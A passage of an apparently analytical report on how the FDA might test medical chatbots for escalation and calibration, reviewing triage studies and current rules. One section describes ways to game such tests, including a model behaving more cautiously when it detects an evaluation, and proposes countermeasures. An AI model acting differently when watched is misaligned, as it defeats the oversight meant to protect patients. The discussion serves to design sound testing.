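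S.1, the escalation element, covers whether the product gives the right advice, how quickly it does so, and whether it keeps to that advice. Suppose a user complains of indigestion, then mentions sweating, and a few messages later says that an arm aches. The examiner would measure how long the chatbot took to send the user to hospital, and check whether it changed its advice when the user insisted it was only heartburn. Sending everyone to hospital would also count as harmful.

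S.3, the calibration element, treats false confidence as a safety failure in itself. If two guidelines disagree about a treatment, a chatbot that confidently recommends one of them could fail even if many doctors would have made the same choice. Ordinary medical exams have no equivalent. But if the FDA combined all ten elements into one score, a product could make up for poor deferral with excellent pharmacology, so each safety element would need its own pass mark.

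### From test cases to patients

The FDA accepts that test cases may not establish how a product will work in practice. Innolitics lists five ways to confirm the results, in order of increasing rigour and exposure to patients:

- running the product on past patients' data
- "shadow" use, in which the product processes current cases but the people treating the patients do not see its output
- conversations with actors trained to play patients
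- review of real cases by clinicians
- a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial

Not every product would need a prospective study.

Shadow use is particularly good for measuring missed handovers. Every patient sees a clinician anyway, so researchers can find out what happened to the patients the AI would not have handed over, and its mistakes hurt nobody. Shadow use also comes closest to a trainee's supervised year. But it works less well for a chatbot used at home, because many users would not otherwise have seen a clinician. For them, researchers would have to arrange follow-up or rely on actors, who can only present the illnesses in their scripts.

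Where there is no single correct output, the FDA suggests comparing the product with a consensus of qualified clinicians or with the median clinician in practice. Both standards are reasonable for a written summary, but for escalation they could require a product to copy doctors' defensive medicine in order to pass. Where the records show what eventually happened to the patient, that outcome is a better standard.

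### How one product might be tested

Suppose a company seeks approval for a chatbot that assesses chest pain at home. The FDA has not published test cases or pass marks, so the numbers here are invented.

For the escalation test, the examiner creates conversations from the records of 1,000 past patients who turned out to have a dangerous condition and 1,000 who did not. To pass, the chatbot must send at least 995 of the dangerous cases to hospital and at most 200 of the harmless ones. The limit on harmless cases is needed because a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would otherwise pass.

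With these numbers, a system that misses 0.3% of dangerous cases has about a 92% chance of staying within the limit of five, while one that misses 1% has about a 7% chance. A smaller test that allowed no misses would sound stricter but be less fair. With 300 dangerous cases, a system that misses 0.5% of them would fail nearly 80% of the time.

The calibration test can be much smaller because examiners, unlike hospitals, can choose the patients. Instead of following about 13,000 ordinary patients, they can concentrate on those for whom the AI has a 3% chance of error, the only ones for whom the 1.3% and 6% thresholds lead to different decisions. The careful system, which uses the 1.3% threshold, refers all of these patients and the careless one refers none, so 50 such cases would be enough to tell the two systems apart.

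The examiner would first have to find such cases, which vary from product to product. One way is to switch off the chatbot's handover function, run it on thousands of cases with known answers, and see which kinds it gets wrong about 3% of the time. This would be impractical with a doctor but is cheap with software. The examiner could then add cases with a missing blood test or a recently withdrawn guideline, where the chatbot should hand over or state what is in doubt.

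An obvious alternative is to score the chatbot's stated confidence, but the usual scores can miss the errors that matter most. A common one, the *Brier score*, squares the gap between the stated confidence *c* and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is *a*, the average penalty is

*a*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *a*)*c*²,

which is lowest when *c* equals *a*, so honesty is the best strategy. Any other value of *c* adds (*c* − *a*)². A system that states 99.5% when its true accuracy is 97% therefore adds only about 0.0006 to its penalty, while one that states 60% when the truth is 70% adds 0.01, or 16 times as much. Yet with a referral threshold of 1.3%, the first mistake makes the system keep a patient it should have referred, and the second changes nothing, because the system refers the patient either way. An examiner should therefore grade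 the handovers themselves.

### How a developer could game the test

The simplest way to cheat on the test would be to train the model on the answers. The FDA recognises that published test cases can end up in a model's training data, and that they may not represent real patients. Keeping the cases secret would help, but only until the first sitting if the chatbot runs on its developer's servers, because the developer could record every question. The examiner would then have to run a sealed copy of the product or use new cases for each sitting.

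Retakes could also let a system pass by chance. Suppose the developer of the system that misses 1% of dangerous cases makes a trivial change after each failure and tries again on new cases. After ten attempts, the system would have about an even chance of having passed at least once, although it would be no safer. The USMLE limits candidates to four attempts at each step, but even under that limit this system would pass about a quarter of the time.

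A product may also behave better in an exam than with patients. Volkswagen deliberately built diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only then. A language model could end up doing the same by accident. Exam cases tend to be tidy, with the patient's age and sex in the first sentence, so a chatbot trained to be cautious on such cases may be cautious mainly when a case is written that way. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading language models could often distinguish evaluations from real use. McCoy, an expert interviewed in a Medscape article reposted by Awesome Capital (2026), described a "fragile frontier", where a model excels at one test and fails badly at another.

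Finally, a developer could pass the test with a referral threshold of 1.3% and then raise it to 6%. The FDA wants to test the product as the developer intends to deploy it. That rules out submitting a more cautious version for the test, but it can't prevent a later change. In the example, the higher threshold saves the developer $4.50 per patient, or $450,000 a year with 100,000 patients. If losing approval would cost the developer $5 million, raising the threshold is profitable unless the yearly chance of being caught is above 9%.

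A regulator could do that by having actors use the live product unannounced, as restaurant chains do with mystery shoppers. The chatbot could not easily tell them from ordinary users, and a few dozen uncertain cases would show whether its threshold for escalating had been raised. Without such checks, an exam gives developers no reason to keep the chatbot cautious after it passes.

### Products that change after approval

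A chatbot may change soon after passing an exam in a way that a doctor would not, particularly if it runs on another company's language model and that company updates it. The FDA is considering having the original tests repeated whenever a product changes, possibly under a *predetermined change control plan*, which lets a manufacturer make agreed kinds of changes without a new application. It has also suggested that model developers could voluntarily file confidential technical details and promise to give notice of updates, but it acknowledges that they have little incentive to disclose anything.

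The agency also asked a more radical question, whether to accept more uncertainty about a product before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The monitoring would involve repeating the tests, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for drift in performance. Innolitics strongly favours this trade. It argues that studies before approval can bankrupt a company that has no revenue yet, and that they test one version of a product on one population, while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. Innolitics has promoted the idea since 2024 and sells related services, but its point about unpredictable failures is sound.

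The trade is particularly risky for handover, because missed cases are rare and nobody reports them. Suppose a chatbot handles 100,000 conversations a month without referring the user, and an update doubles its error rate in those conversations from 0.5% to 1%. That causes 500 more errors in the first month. Clinicians who reviewed a random 1,000 of the conversations would find, on average, ten errors instead of five. If ten or more errors triggered an alarm, they would catch the change in the first month only about half the time. They would also miss some errors completely, because a transcript doesn't include a symptom the patient forgot to mention.

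Repeating the escalation and calibration tests before each update goes live would protect patients much better. When another company makes the change without notice, the manufacturer could still rerun the tests every night, as Innolitics proposed to the FDA in 2024. So the FDA could reasonably accept fewer clinical studies in exchange for monitoring, but it should not relax these tests, which are easy to repeat.

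### What the comments asked for

Patients, healthcare providers and device companies all commented on the paper (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). The AMA said it had called for risk-based oversight. Pennic reported that ATA Action, the telemedicine group, asked for predetermined change control plans and for joint federal and state "sandboxes", which are supervised trials under relaxed rules.

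The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) makes a more detailed case on behalf of businesses, including device manufacturers and AI developers. The Chamber liked the two axes but did not want a product's position on them to determine automatically which kind of FDA review it needs. It feared that sharp boundaries would lead manufacturers to "design around category boundaries rather than around actual risk." That would be another form of gaming, and the Chamber is right that a gradual scale would discourage it.

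The Chamber also rejected the comparison with doctors. It wanted the FDA to test specific tasks and avoid any claim that a product has general "competency". But its list of tasks includes recognising when a case needs escalation, and it asked the FDA to consider the harm from both over-escalation and under-escalation. A major business lobby therefore accepts testing for escalation, the part of the plan that matters most for handover. It disagrees with the FDA about what companies may claim after passing and who writes the tests, which it wants industry and standards bodies to be closely involved in. If companies chose the pass mark, they would have reason to choose one that suited the thresholds they already use.

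The sharpest disagreement is over software for patients. The FDA suggested that it may deserve a higher risk rating than software for clinicians, because patients are less able to recognise a wrong answer (Applied Clinical Trials, *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The Chamber replied that a tool that gathers information for a patient's next appointment is much less risky than one that recommends changing a dose immediately. That is true if the appointment takes place, but a patient whom the tool has wrongly reassured may cancel it.

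### Who has the authority to test

The FDA was right to be cautious about its legal powers. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts doubt the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties and expect confusion between regulators. Congress gave the FDA control of medical devices, but the states have regulated medical practice since the nineteenth century, and a chatbot that diagnoses and prescribes by itself is arguably both a device and a practitioner.

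Industry groups argue that the FDA needs no new powers. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that, after the 2024 advisory meeting, AdvaMed told the FDA it could already regulate generative AI adequately, while the American College of Radiology said the agency needed to update its review pathways. AdvaMed is probably right about products that are clearly devices, since the FDA can already ask their makers for evidence of safety. Tests of escalation and calibration would be a new kind of evidence, but the FDA could ask for them under its existing power. However, Congress has excluded some health software from the definition of a device, and the Chamber urged the FDA to settle whether each function is a device before assessing its risk. The agency could not require handover tests for a function that fell outside the definition.

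States could fill that gap, but their licensing laws were written for people, and most boards would need new legislation before they could license software or the company behind it. They also lack the staff to build large sets of secret test cases. The FDA or a national body could run the tests while the boards investigate complaints and suspend products, much as the boards already rely on a national exam for doctors. However, federal law can override state safety requirements that add to the FDA's own for a particular device. Until legislators or the courts settle these questions, in a state that licenses only people, a chatbot outside the device definition would face no test by the FDA or the state board of when it hands patients over.

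## How cautious medical AI is where no rule requires caution

The FDA's escalation tests are only a proposal, so the companies behind health chatbots still decide when to send a user to a doctor. If supporters of regulation are right, independent testers should find chatbots failing to refer users who need a doctor, whereas such errors should be rare if the market already rewards caution. Researchers' tests in 2025 and 2026 gave mixed results. Chatbots now recognise most textbook emergencies, but they tend to tone down their advice in conversation and are poor at noticing when they know too little to advise.

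### Missed emergencies in ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service for health questions, on 7 January 2026, the day after the FDA relaxed its guidance. Within seven weeks, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues published an independent test of it, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with symptoms and history only and one that added findings such as blood tests. The researchers then varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, which gave 960 responses. In each, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

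ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours in 33 of the 64 responses to emergencies (52%). It also erred in the other direction, recommending more care than necessary in 65% of responses to patients who could have stayed at home. It seems to have had trouble telling the cases apart, because a referral threshold set too high would explain only the first kind of error. Moving the threshold would have reduced one kind of error at the expense of the other.

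The 52% figure comes from two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In one response, ChatGPT Health noted that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted this because the patient could still speak in full sentences. It missed no emergencies in another 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. The misses were therefore in emergencies that have to be recognised from how the illness is likely to progress, and two illnesses are too few to estimate how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies of this kind.

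The test of its crisis banner is harder to dismiss. OpenAI had chosen to build this safeguard, which links users with suicidal thoughts to the 988 crisis line, but it did not work properly. The banner appeared in all 16 responses to a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, but in none of the 16 responses when the same patient also supplied normal test results. It appeared for only four of the 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, and was more reliable for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had.

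### How much the answer format matters

Ramaswamy and colleagues made ChatGPT Health answer by choosing a letter and forbade it to ask questions, which is not how people use a chatbot. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the same 60 vignettes. The researchers could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in Australia. With the original instructions, 17% of the six models' responses to the asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes recommended care that was not urgent enough. The figure rose to 50% when the researchers reworded the vignettes as a patient might and let the models answer freely. It fell to 21% when they kept the new wording but required a single letter.

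All of the misses in free text were answers that the scorers had classed as "within 24–48 hours". For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the models typically told patients to check their glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or they could not check. A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers rated 20 of 23 as safe and did not agree that the asthma patient necessarily needed emergency care. In about 60% of all free-text answers, escalation depended on something the patient had to find out or report.

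So the 52% does not measure the chance that ChatGPT Health fails someone in an emergency. But conditional advice relies on the patient to check whether the condition applies and then get care. That suits someone who has a glucose meter and reads the whole answer, but someone with ketoacidosis may be alone, confused and without a meter, and no clinician will know about the conversation.

A larger test found the same softening in conversation. Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026) gathered 914 cases from five public datasets for *AcuityBench* and had emergency physicians judge most of them, with five physicians per case. Twelve models answered the 527 clear-cut cases in two ways, by choosing a level of urgency and by replying as they would to a user. Another model inferred the level of urgency from the replies. That model's ratings agreed with those of human raters about as often as the humans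 agreed with one another.

| Model | Too little urgency when choosing a level | Too little urgency in conversation | Too much urgency in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% | 25.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 17.8% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 16.5% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 10.6% | 15.4% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.4% | 35.7% | 2.5% |

All 12 models under-escalated more, and over-escalated less, in conversation than when they had to choose a level of urgency. In emergencies, they often opened with a mild suggestion, such as calling a doctor, and only later listed the signs that should send someone to hospital. This is some of the best evidence for regulation, because the errors lean towards too little care and the models often choose the right level when they have to pick one. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate of the 12 at choosing a level, yet in conversation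 it conveyed too little urgency in a quarter of cases. Some of those replies may have been reasonable conditional plans, so the true rate of bad advice is probably lower.

### Tests of newer models

Researchers testing single specialties have found lower rates of under-escalation than the 52% for ChatGPT Health, although the cases differ too much for a direct comparison. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which covers respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in 4 of 50 responses to high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models chose the right triage level 89% of the time across 50 vignettes. They generally recognised the emergencies and more often confused patients who needed a routine appointment with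 those who could wait at home. Half of the vignettes were emergencies, so a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would have scored 50%.

Caution remains weaker in mental health. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT conveyed too little urgency in 10% of responses, Gemini in 16% and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in 22%. Even ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in only 12 of the 30 cases that called for one.

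Dedicated triage tools have a longer record. The review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found under-escalation rates of 2% to 17% and over-escalation rates of 8% to 29%. No study in the review reported serious harm attributed to the AI. This is somewhat reassuring, but the rates come from samples of 126 to 877 assessments, which are probably too small to reveal a harm that affects one patient in several thousand.

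The most recent independent test measured both whether models recognise an emergency and whether they recognise that information is missing. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in September 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on CARE-Bench, a benchmark that reveals a patient's story in stages. At each stage the model must ask a question or recommend self-care, a routine visit or urgent care. GPT-5.6 Sol chose urgent care at all 26 points that called for it, but asked a question at only 10 of the 37 points where it should have. The other four models did so at between zero and four of those 37 points.

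You et al. switched off or minimised the models' extended reasoning to imitate fast, cheap services, so the same models may do better with more reasoning. OpenAI has also since released newer models, whose published health results come from the company itself. Still, failing to ask questions is a serious flaw in a system that works alone. If a user with chest pain doesn't mention diabetes and the chatbot doesn't ask, it may not identify the case as one it should hand over.

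Asking a model directly whether it has enough information does not solve the problem. A study by You and colleagues tried this with Jev, a commercial model designed to return probabilities. Jev flagged 36 of the 37 points at which information was missing, but also 54 of the 98 at which it wasn't. The researchers then used separate cases to choose a cut-off that kept false alarms below 10%. On the test cases, this cut-off flagged 26 of the 37 points and raised false alarms at 15% of the others. A developer who set a referral threshold this way would have to keep checking it as the mix of patients changed.

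### Confidence and knowing when not to answer

Goodman and Morgan based their technical complaint partly on MetaMedQA, a test that Maxime Griot and colleagues published in Nature Communications in January 2025. Griot's team took medical exam questions and added two options, "none of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". They removed the correct option from some questions and included others that were unanswerable because they were malformed or concerned an organ that does not exist. Most of the 12 models never chose "I don't know" on the unanswerable questions. GPT-4o, the most accurate model, rarely did, though it improved when the researchers described the kinds of traps in the test in detail.

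Those models are now obsolete, but Goodman and Morgan wrote in the present tense that AI is "much worse at knowing when to ask for help" than at passing exams. Newer results suggest this is still true, though the gap has narrowed. In the test by Tahermazandarani and colleagues described earlier, GPT-5 became less confident when the right answer was missing, but still seldom chose the option for saying there was insufficient information.

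A chatbot's stated confidence can be almost useless for catching triage errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested each chatbot on 112 vignettes and asked for a confidence rating with every answer. The chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of cases, including all 23 emergencies that they under-escalated. A rule that sent low-confidence answers to a clinician would therefore have caught none of those 23.

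Numerical probabilities were more informative, but not reliably so. On CARE-Bench, the gap between confidence and accuracy (ECE) ranged from 0.133 for DeepSeek Flash to 0.317 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.241. On emergency-referral conversations from HealthBench, GPT-5.6 Sol's gap was 0.069. A company could truthfully advertise the 0.069 figure even if its users' cases more often resembled those in CARE-Bench.

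Models' answers also reflect less uncertainty than doctors' judgements. Linzmayer and colleagues kept 217 cases on which the emergency physicians had disagreed and sampled each model's answer five times. The models' answers clustered more tightly than the physicians' judgements. Yet when the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the panel's ratings and asked it to explain the disagreement, a physician who reviewed 20 of its explanations rated them 4.75 out of 5 on average. This supports the claim that developers could build in more caution than they do, because the model can describe uncertainty very well when someone points it out, but its default answers don't reflect that ability.

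### The disappearing disclaimer

The clearest example of developers removing caution comes from a 2025 study by Sonali Sharma and colleagues, which compared chatbots released since 2022. They gave the language models 500 health questions, and gave the models that could read images 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. They counted as disclaimers only statements that the AI was not a doctor or could not give medical advice. The share of answers to health questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to under 1% in 2025. For images, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to about 1% in 2025.

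No law required companies to keep these notices, and they let them lapse as the models improved. A user could reasonably conclude from their absence that the chatbot is now fit to give medical advice. Competition probably contributed, since users find the notices tiresome, but the study examined only the chatbots' answers, not the companies' reasons.

Disclaimers are a poor measure of how well a model hands cases over to a doctor, though, because a disclaimer on every answer doesn't distinguish the cases that need one from the rest. Replacing it with specific advice to see a doctor when the symptoms justify it would have been an improvement. More worryingly, the models were less likely to include the remaining disclaimers on questions about emergencies, drug interactions and laboratory results, where a wrong answer can do immediate harm, than on questions about mental health.

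### What OpenAI measures without being told to

OpenAI has also put substantial work into caution that no regulator required. In May 2025 it released *HealthBench*, the public test of health conversations mentioned earlier. The physicians' marking criteria cover emergency referral, answering under uncertainty and asking for missing context. The table shows scores for three successive models, taken from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Scores are on a scale of 0 to 100 and adjusted so that longer answers gain no advantage.

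| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional (clinicians' tasks) | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |

Most of the recent gains are on the test of tasks that clinicians bring to AI. Scores on the original HealthBench rose by less than two points over three models, and scores on the Consensus version, which covers behaviours that physicians agreed were especially important, did not improve. OpenAI explains that the original test is close to its noise ceiling, meaning that the remaining differences are mostly random. That may be true, but GPT-5.6 Sol's failure to ask questions on CARE-Bench suggests that models could still be much more cautious. Each score also combines many qualities, so a model can gain points by explaining a blood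 test more clearly without making better decisions about when to refer patients.

The HealthBench cases allow a more direct check. You et al. selected 453 of the conversations about emergency referral and asked the models to classify them. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised 98.6% of the emergencies and wrongly sent only 3 of 134 non-emergencies to immediate care. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised 94% of the emergencies and, like GPT-5.6 Sol, was far better at spotting missing information on HealthBench than on CARE-Bench. This suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol's results are not just due to OpenAI training its model for its own test. The two tests also define spotting missing information differently, since HealthBench accepts advice of the form "go to hospital if", whereas CARE-Bench requires a question.

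Four months after the ChatGPT Health test, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, the model available to free users, had become better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. Physicians compared its answers with those of other physicians, who had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Across 3,500 reviewed responses, they found that the model missed warning signs or a needed referral less often than the physicians did. More than 260 physicians have helped OpenAI assess its answers. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that physicians also tested the health product with connected health data before its full US launch that July.

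OpenAI chose the cases and the comparison, so this is weaker evidence than an independent test. It is still evidence against the idea that developers ignore caution unless the law requires it. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, so OpenAI has a reputation to protect. It also faces lawsuits over ChatGPT's conversations with people in distress, so the work was voluntary only in the sense that no product rule required it.

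Developers can compete on these scores too. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists rivals' results on HealthBench Professional beside the company's own, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 60.9 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 52.1. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58.1, lower than its predecessor, although OpenAI ran the Claude tests itself and used a weaker Claude model whenever Fable 5.1 refused to answer. Competition may encourage companies to improve at health in general, but a buyer couldn't tell from such a table which model hands the right patients over to a clinician.

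### Tools that keep a clinician involved

The most cautious designs come from outside the consumer market. In July 2025, researchers at Google described a guardrailed version of AMIE, the company's experimental diagnostic chatbot. It takes a patient's history without giving the patient an individual diagnosis or treatment advice. It then drafts a summary, a likely diagnosis, a plan and a message to the patient, and sends these to a physician, who can edit them and must approve them before the patient receives any advice.

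The researchers tested AMIE in 60 scenarios with actors as patients, against nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care doctors who worked under the same restriction. Independent assessors preferred AMIE's history-taking and its draft diagnoses and plans. Supervising AMIE also took physicians less time than conducting the consultations themselves. The experiment shows that a chatbot can be useful under this restriction, but not that AMIE can identify doubtful cases, because it passes every case to a physician. Physicians could also begin to approve persuasive drafts as a matter of routine.

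Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, used a more selective design with real patients. Working with OpenAI, it built AI Consult, which runs GPT-4o in the background while a clinician fills in the patient's record. A green signal means the tool found nothing of concern, yellow offers advice the clinician may ignore, and red gives a warning of possible danger that the clinician must read before going on. The signals flag uncertainty about the clinician's decision rather than the AI's own, and the clinician keeps control of the case.

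The 2025 study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, where some clinicians had the tool and others did not. Physicians who reviewed a sample of 5,666 visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. Patients' reported recovery did not differ significantly, consistent with the later Kenyan trial described above. Employees of Penda and OpenAI, who had an interest in the tool's success, ran much of the study. But they also graded the tool's warnings by severity and measured the result in ordinary care, which most sellers of AI have not done.

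### Why some products are more cautious than others

These designs differ from a consumer chatbot roughly as we would expect from the earlier cost argument. At Penda the clinician is already in the room, so a red warning takes up only a minute or two. The clinic also pays the staff, answers to the patients and chooses the tool's settings, so it bears more of the consequences of a threshold set too high or too low than a distant software company does. AMIE was a research project, and Google lost no sales by sending every case to a physician.

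OpenAI pays nothing when ChatGPT tells a user to go to hospital, so it saves no money on clinicians by under-escalating. It probably also pays for very little of the harm from a missed emergency. The top and bottom of the formula for the developer's threshold, *R*/(*sL*), would then both be tiny, and the threshold could be high or low. The ChatGPT Health test found errors in both directions, which is equally consistent with a company that has no strong financial reason to find the right threshold and with one that tried hard but found the task difficult.

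Some of the missing caution would be easy and inexpensive to add. Fraile Navarro and colleagues added an instruction asking models to reason as a frontline clinician and to consider separately how serious a condition might be and how soon it should be treated. GPT-5.3 Instant then chose an acceptable level in 90% of cases, compared with 74% to 87% in the study's main formats. This was a single run, and two Claude models did worse when the instruction was combined with extended reasoning, mostly because they over-escalated. But if a paragraph of text can change accuracy this much, technical difficulty and expense don't fully explain why a company leaves its product unchanged, and the company may not have measured the problem.

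It is harder to tell how much caution comes from fear of regulation. The Google researchers said AMIE was restricted partly because only licensed professionals may give individual diagnoses and treatment plans. The best example of voluntary caution was therefore partly a response to existing law, which supports the view that rules matter even before anyone enforces them. OpenAI, by contrast, says ChatGPT supports medical care and does not replace it, though users' questions often amount to asking whether they need a doctor. A company that expects regulators to accept that description has less reason to prepare for an escalation test.

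Legal pressure can't be the whole explanation, because products under similar pressure differ. Grok 4.1 under-escalated high-risk respiratory cases nearly three times as often as ChatGPT-5.5, though both companies sell in the United States. The gap could reflect how much each company cares, or only how capable its model was. The comparison is also imprecise, because it uses only 50 responses from each model.

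### A study that could separate the causes

None of these researchers compared the same product with and without a rule. The products they compared differ in their models, users, owners and purposes. Most of the researchers tested them on written cases, so they cannot say how many patients were harmed. A low error rate could result from market pressure, the company's fear of lawsuits, or simply a better model. A high error rate does not prove that a rule would have lowered it.

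A better test would compare the same product in two jurisdictions. If the European Union began to require chatbots to pass an escalation test and the United States did not, researchers could pose as users in Ireland and the US and present the same secret cases every month. Using Ireland would keep both sets of conversations in English. The researchers would have to start before legislators voted, since companies often change a product while a rule is under debate. They would answer the chatbot's questions from a script and score under-escalation and over-escalation separately.

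Suppose the chatbot initially under-escalates 12% of emergencies in both Ireland and the US, and that after the rule takes effect, the rate falls to 6% in Ireland and 9% in the US. If we take the US drop of three percentage points as an estimate of how much Ireland's rate would have fallen anyway as models got better, the rule's effect is the other three points of Ireland's drop. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, researchers would need about 3,000 emergency conversations in each country both before and after the rule, or 12,000 in all, and more if many of them repeated the same cases. They could afford this many by using software to play the patients.

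The main problem with such a study is that the company might release its European version everywhere. The American rate would then also fall to 6%, and the researchers would find no effect from a rule that had worked in both places. A regulator could avoid this by introducing the test in stages and choosing at random which companies had to pass it first. The later group would serve as the comparison, although those companies might also start preparing early. If they became just as cautious before their turn, the reason might be either the expected rule or market pressure. To distinguish between the two, researchers would need a third group of companies that expected no rule.

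## What current rules require and whether they change product design

No study has yet directly measured whether the rules already in force change product design. The best available evidence is indirect and consists of what each rule requires, which designs it makes cheaper or more expensive, and what companies did once it applied. Most of the rules in the United States and Europe concern what developers tell clinicians and buyers, and hardly any require a system to hand over an uncertain case. One of the most important rules, the FDA's exemption for clinical decision support, even makes it more expensive to build software that escalates urgent cases.

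### What the FDA exempts

In 2016 Congress removed some clinical decision support from the FDA's control. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets that law. Software escapes regulation as a device only if it meets all four of these criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing or continuous glucose readings.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
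- It gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

Software that advises patients fails the third criterion and is legally a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against some low-risk products. Developers of tools for doctors have a financial reason to design products that meet all four criteria, because those products avoid FDA review.

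The last criterion is the most relevant to uncertainty. To satisfy it, the FDA recommends that developers identify the intended patients, list the data the software needs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested it. That description should help doctors spot groups of patients on whom the software is untested or unreliable. The output should also show the doctor what is unknown about the individual patient, including missing, corrupted or unexpected data. In one of the agency's examples, a tool suggests treatments for kidney failure and indicates whether any expected information was missing from the record. In another, a tool tracks how much a patient with chronic lung disease walks and reports how many days have no step count.

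The exemption gives developers a reason to build these uncertainty flags, but the flags indicate doubt about the data rather than the answer. The FDA does not ask developers of exempt software for a probability, evidence of calibration, or a point at which the software should decline to answer. It also describes its recommendations as nonbinding and lets developers meet the criterion in other ways.

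A tool with a fixed list of inputs can easily flag missing data, such as a potassium result. This is much harder for a language model that discusses any illness, because the facts it needs depend on the case. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure to ask questions on CARE-Bench suggests that such models often do not detect what is missing.

Showing sources, such as the guideline behind a recommendation, also helps software meet the fourth criterion. Sources are useful to a doctor who has time to read them. But an answer can cite the right guideline and still be wrong for the patient, perhaps because the record omits an allergy, so showing sources is a poor substitute for estimating how likely the answer is to be wrong.

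### One recommendation instead of a list

Until this year, the FDA exempted software only if it gave the doctor several options. Critics argued that this forced developers to add artificial choices to their tools even where guidelines clearly favoured one treatment, according to Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), a law firm's analysis. If the critics were right, the rule changed product design for the worse, because a list that always contains several options can't show a doctor when the software is actually uncertain. However, the critics wanted the rule changed, and they gave no count of the products affected.

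On January 6, 2026, the FDA said it would not enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other criteria. For example, a diagnostic tool may now name one disease if the alternatives are "highly improbable".

Developers can use this freedom safely only if the software estimates its own chance of error well. The FDA gives no figure for "highly improbable" and does not review these tools before sale. The old rule made some clear cases look uncertain. Under the new one, suppose a developer shows a single diagnosis whenever the software is at least 95% confident. If the software is overconfident and only 80% of those diagnoses are right, doctors will see a wrong diagnosis in one of every five such cases, without the alternatives that a list would have included.

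The other change that day made less practical difference, because software for urgent decisions still counts as a device. The FDA had treated such software as failing the third criterion. It now treats it as failing the fourth, because a doctor who must act immediately is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) recounts that critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had complained that the agency's earlier conditions arguably had no basis in the statute. The change ties the limit on urgent software more closely to the statute's wording.

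### Why an alarm costs more than a list

The limit on urgent software affects escalation directly. The FDA's own examples show similar tools on either side of it:

| The FDA does not intend to regulate | The FDA regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicting a patient's future risk of heart attack and similar events | Predicting the same events within the next 24 hours |
| Recommending a care pathway for chronic back pain, such as referral to a surgeon | Recommending a pathway for acute back pain after an injury |
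| Estimating the risk of death 90 days or a year after a lung transplant | Predicting death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation |

Software that detects a life-threatening condition such as stroke or sepsis and alerts a clinician is also a medical device. A developer can therefore add routine referrals to a product without FDA review, but needs review to add urgent ones.

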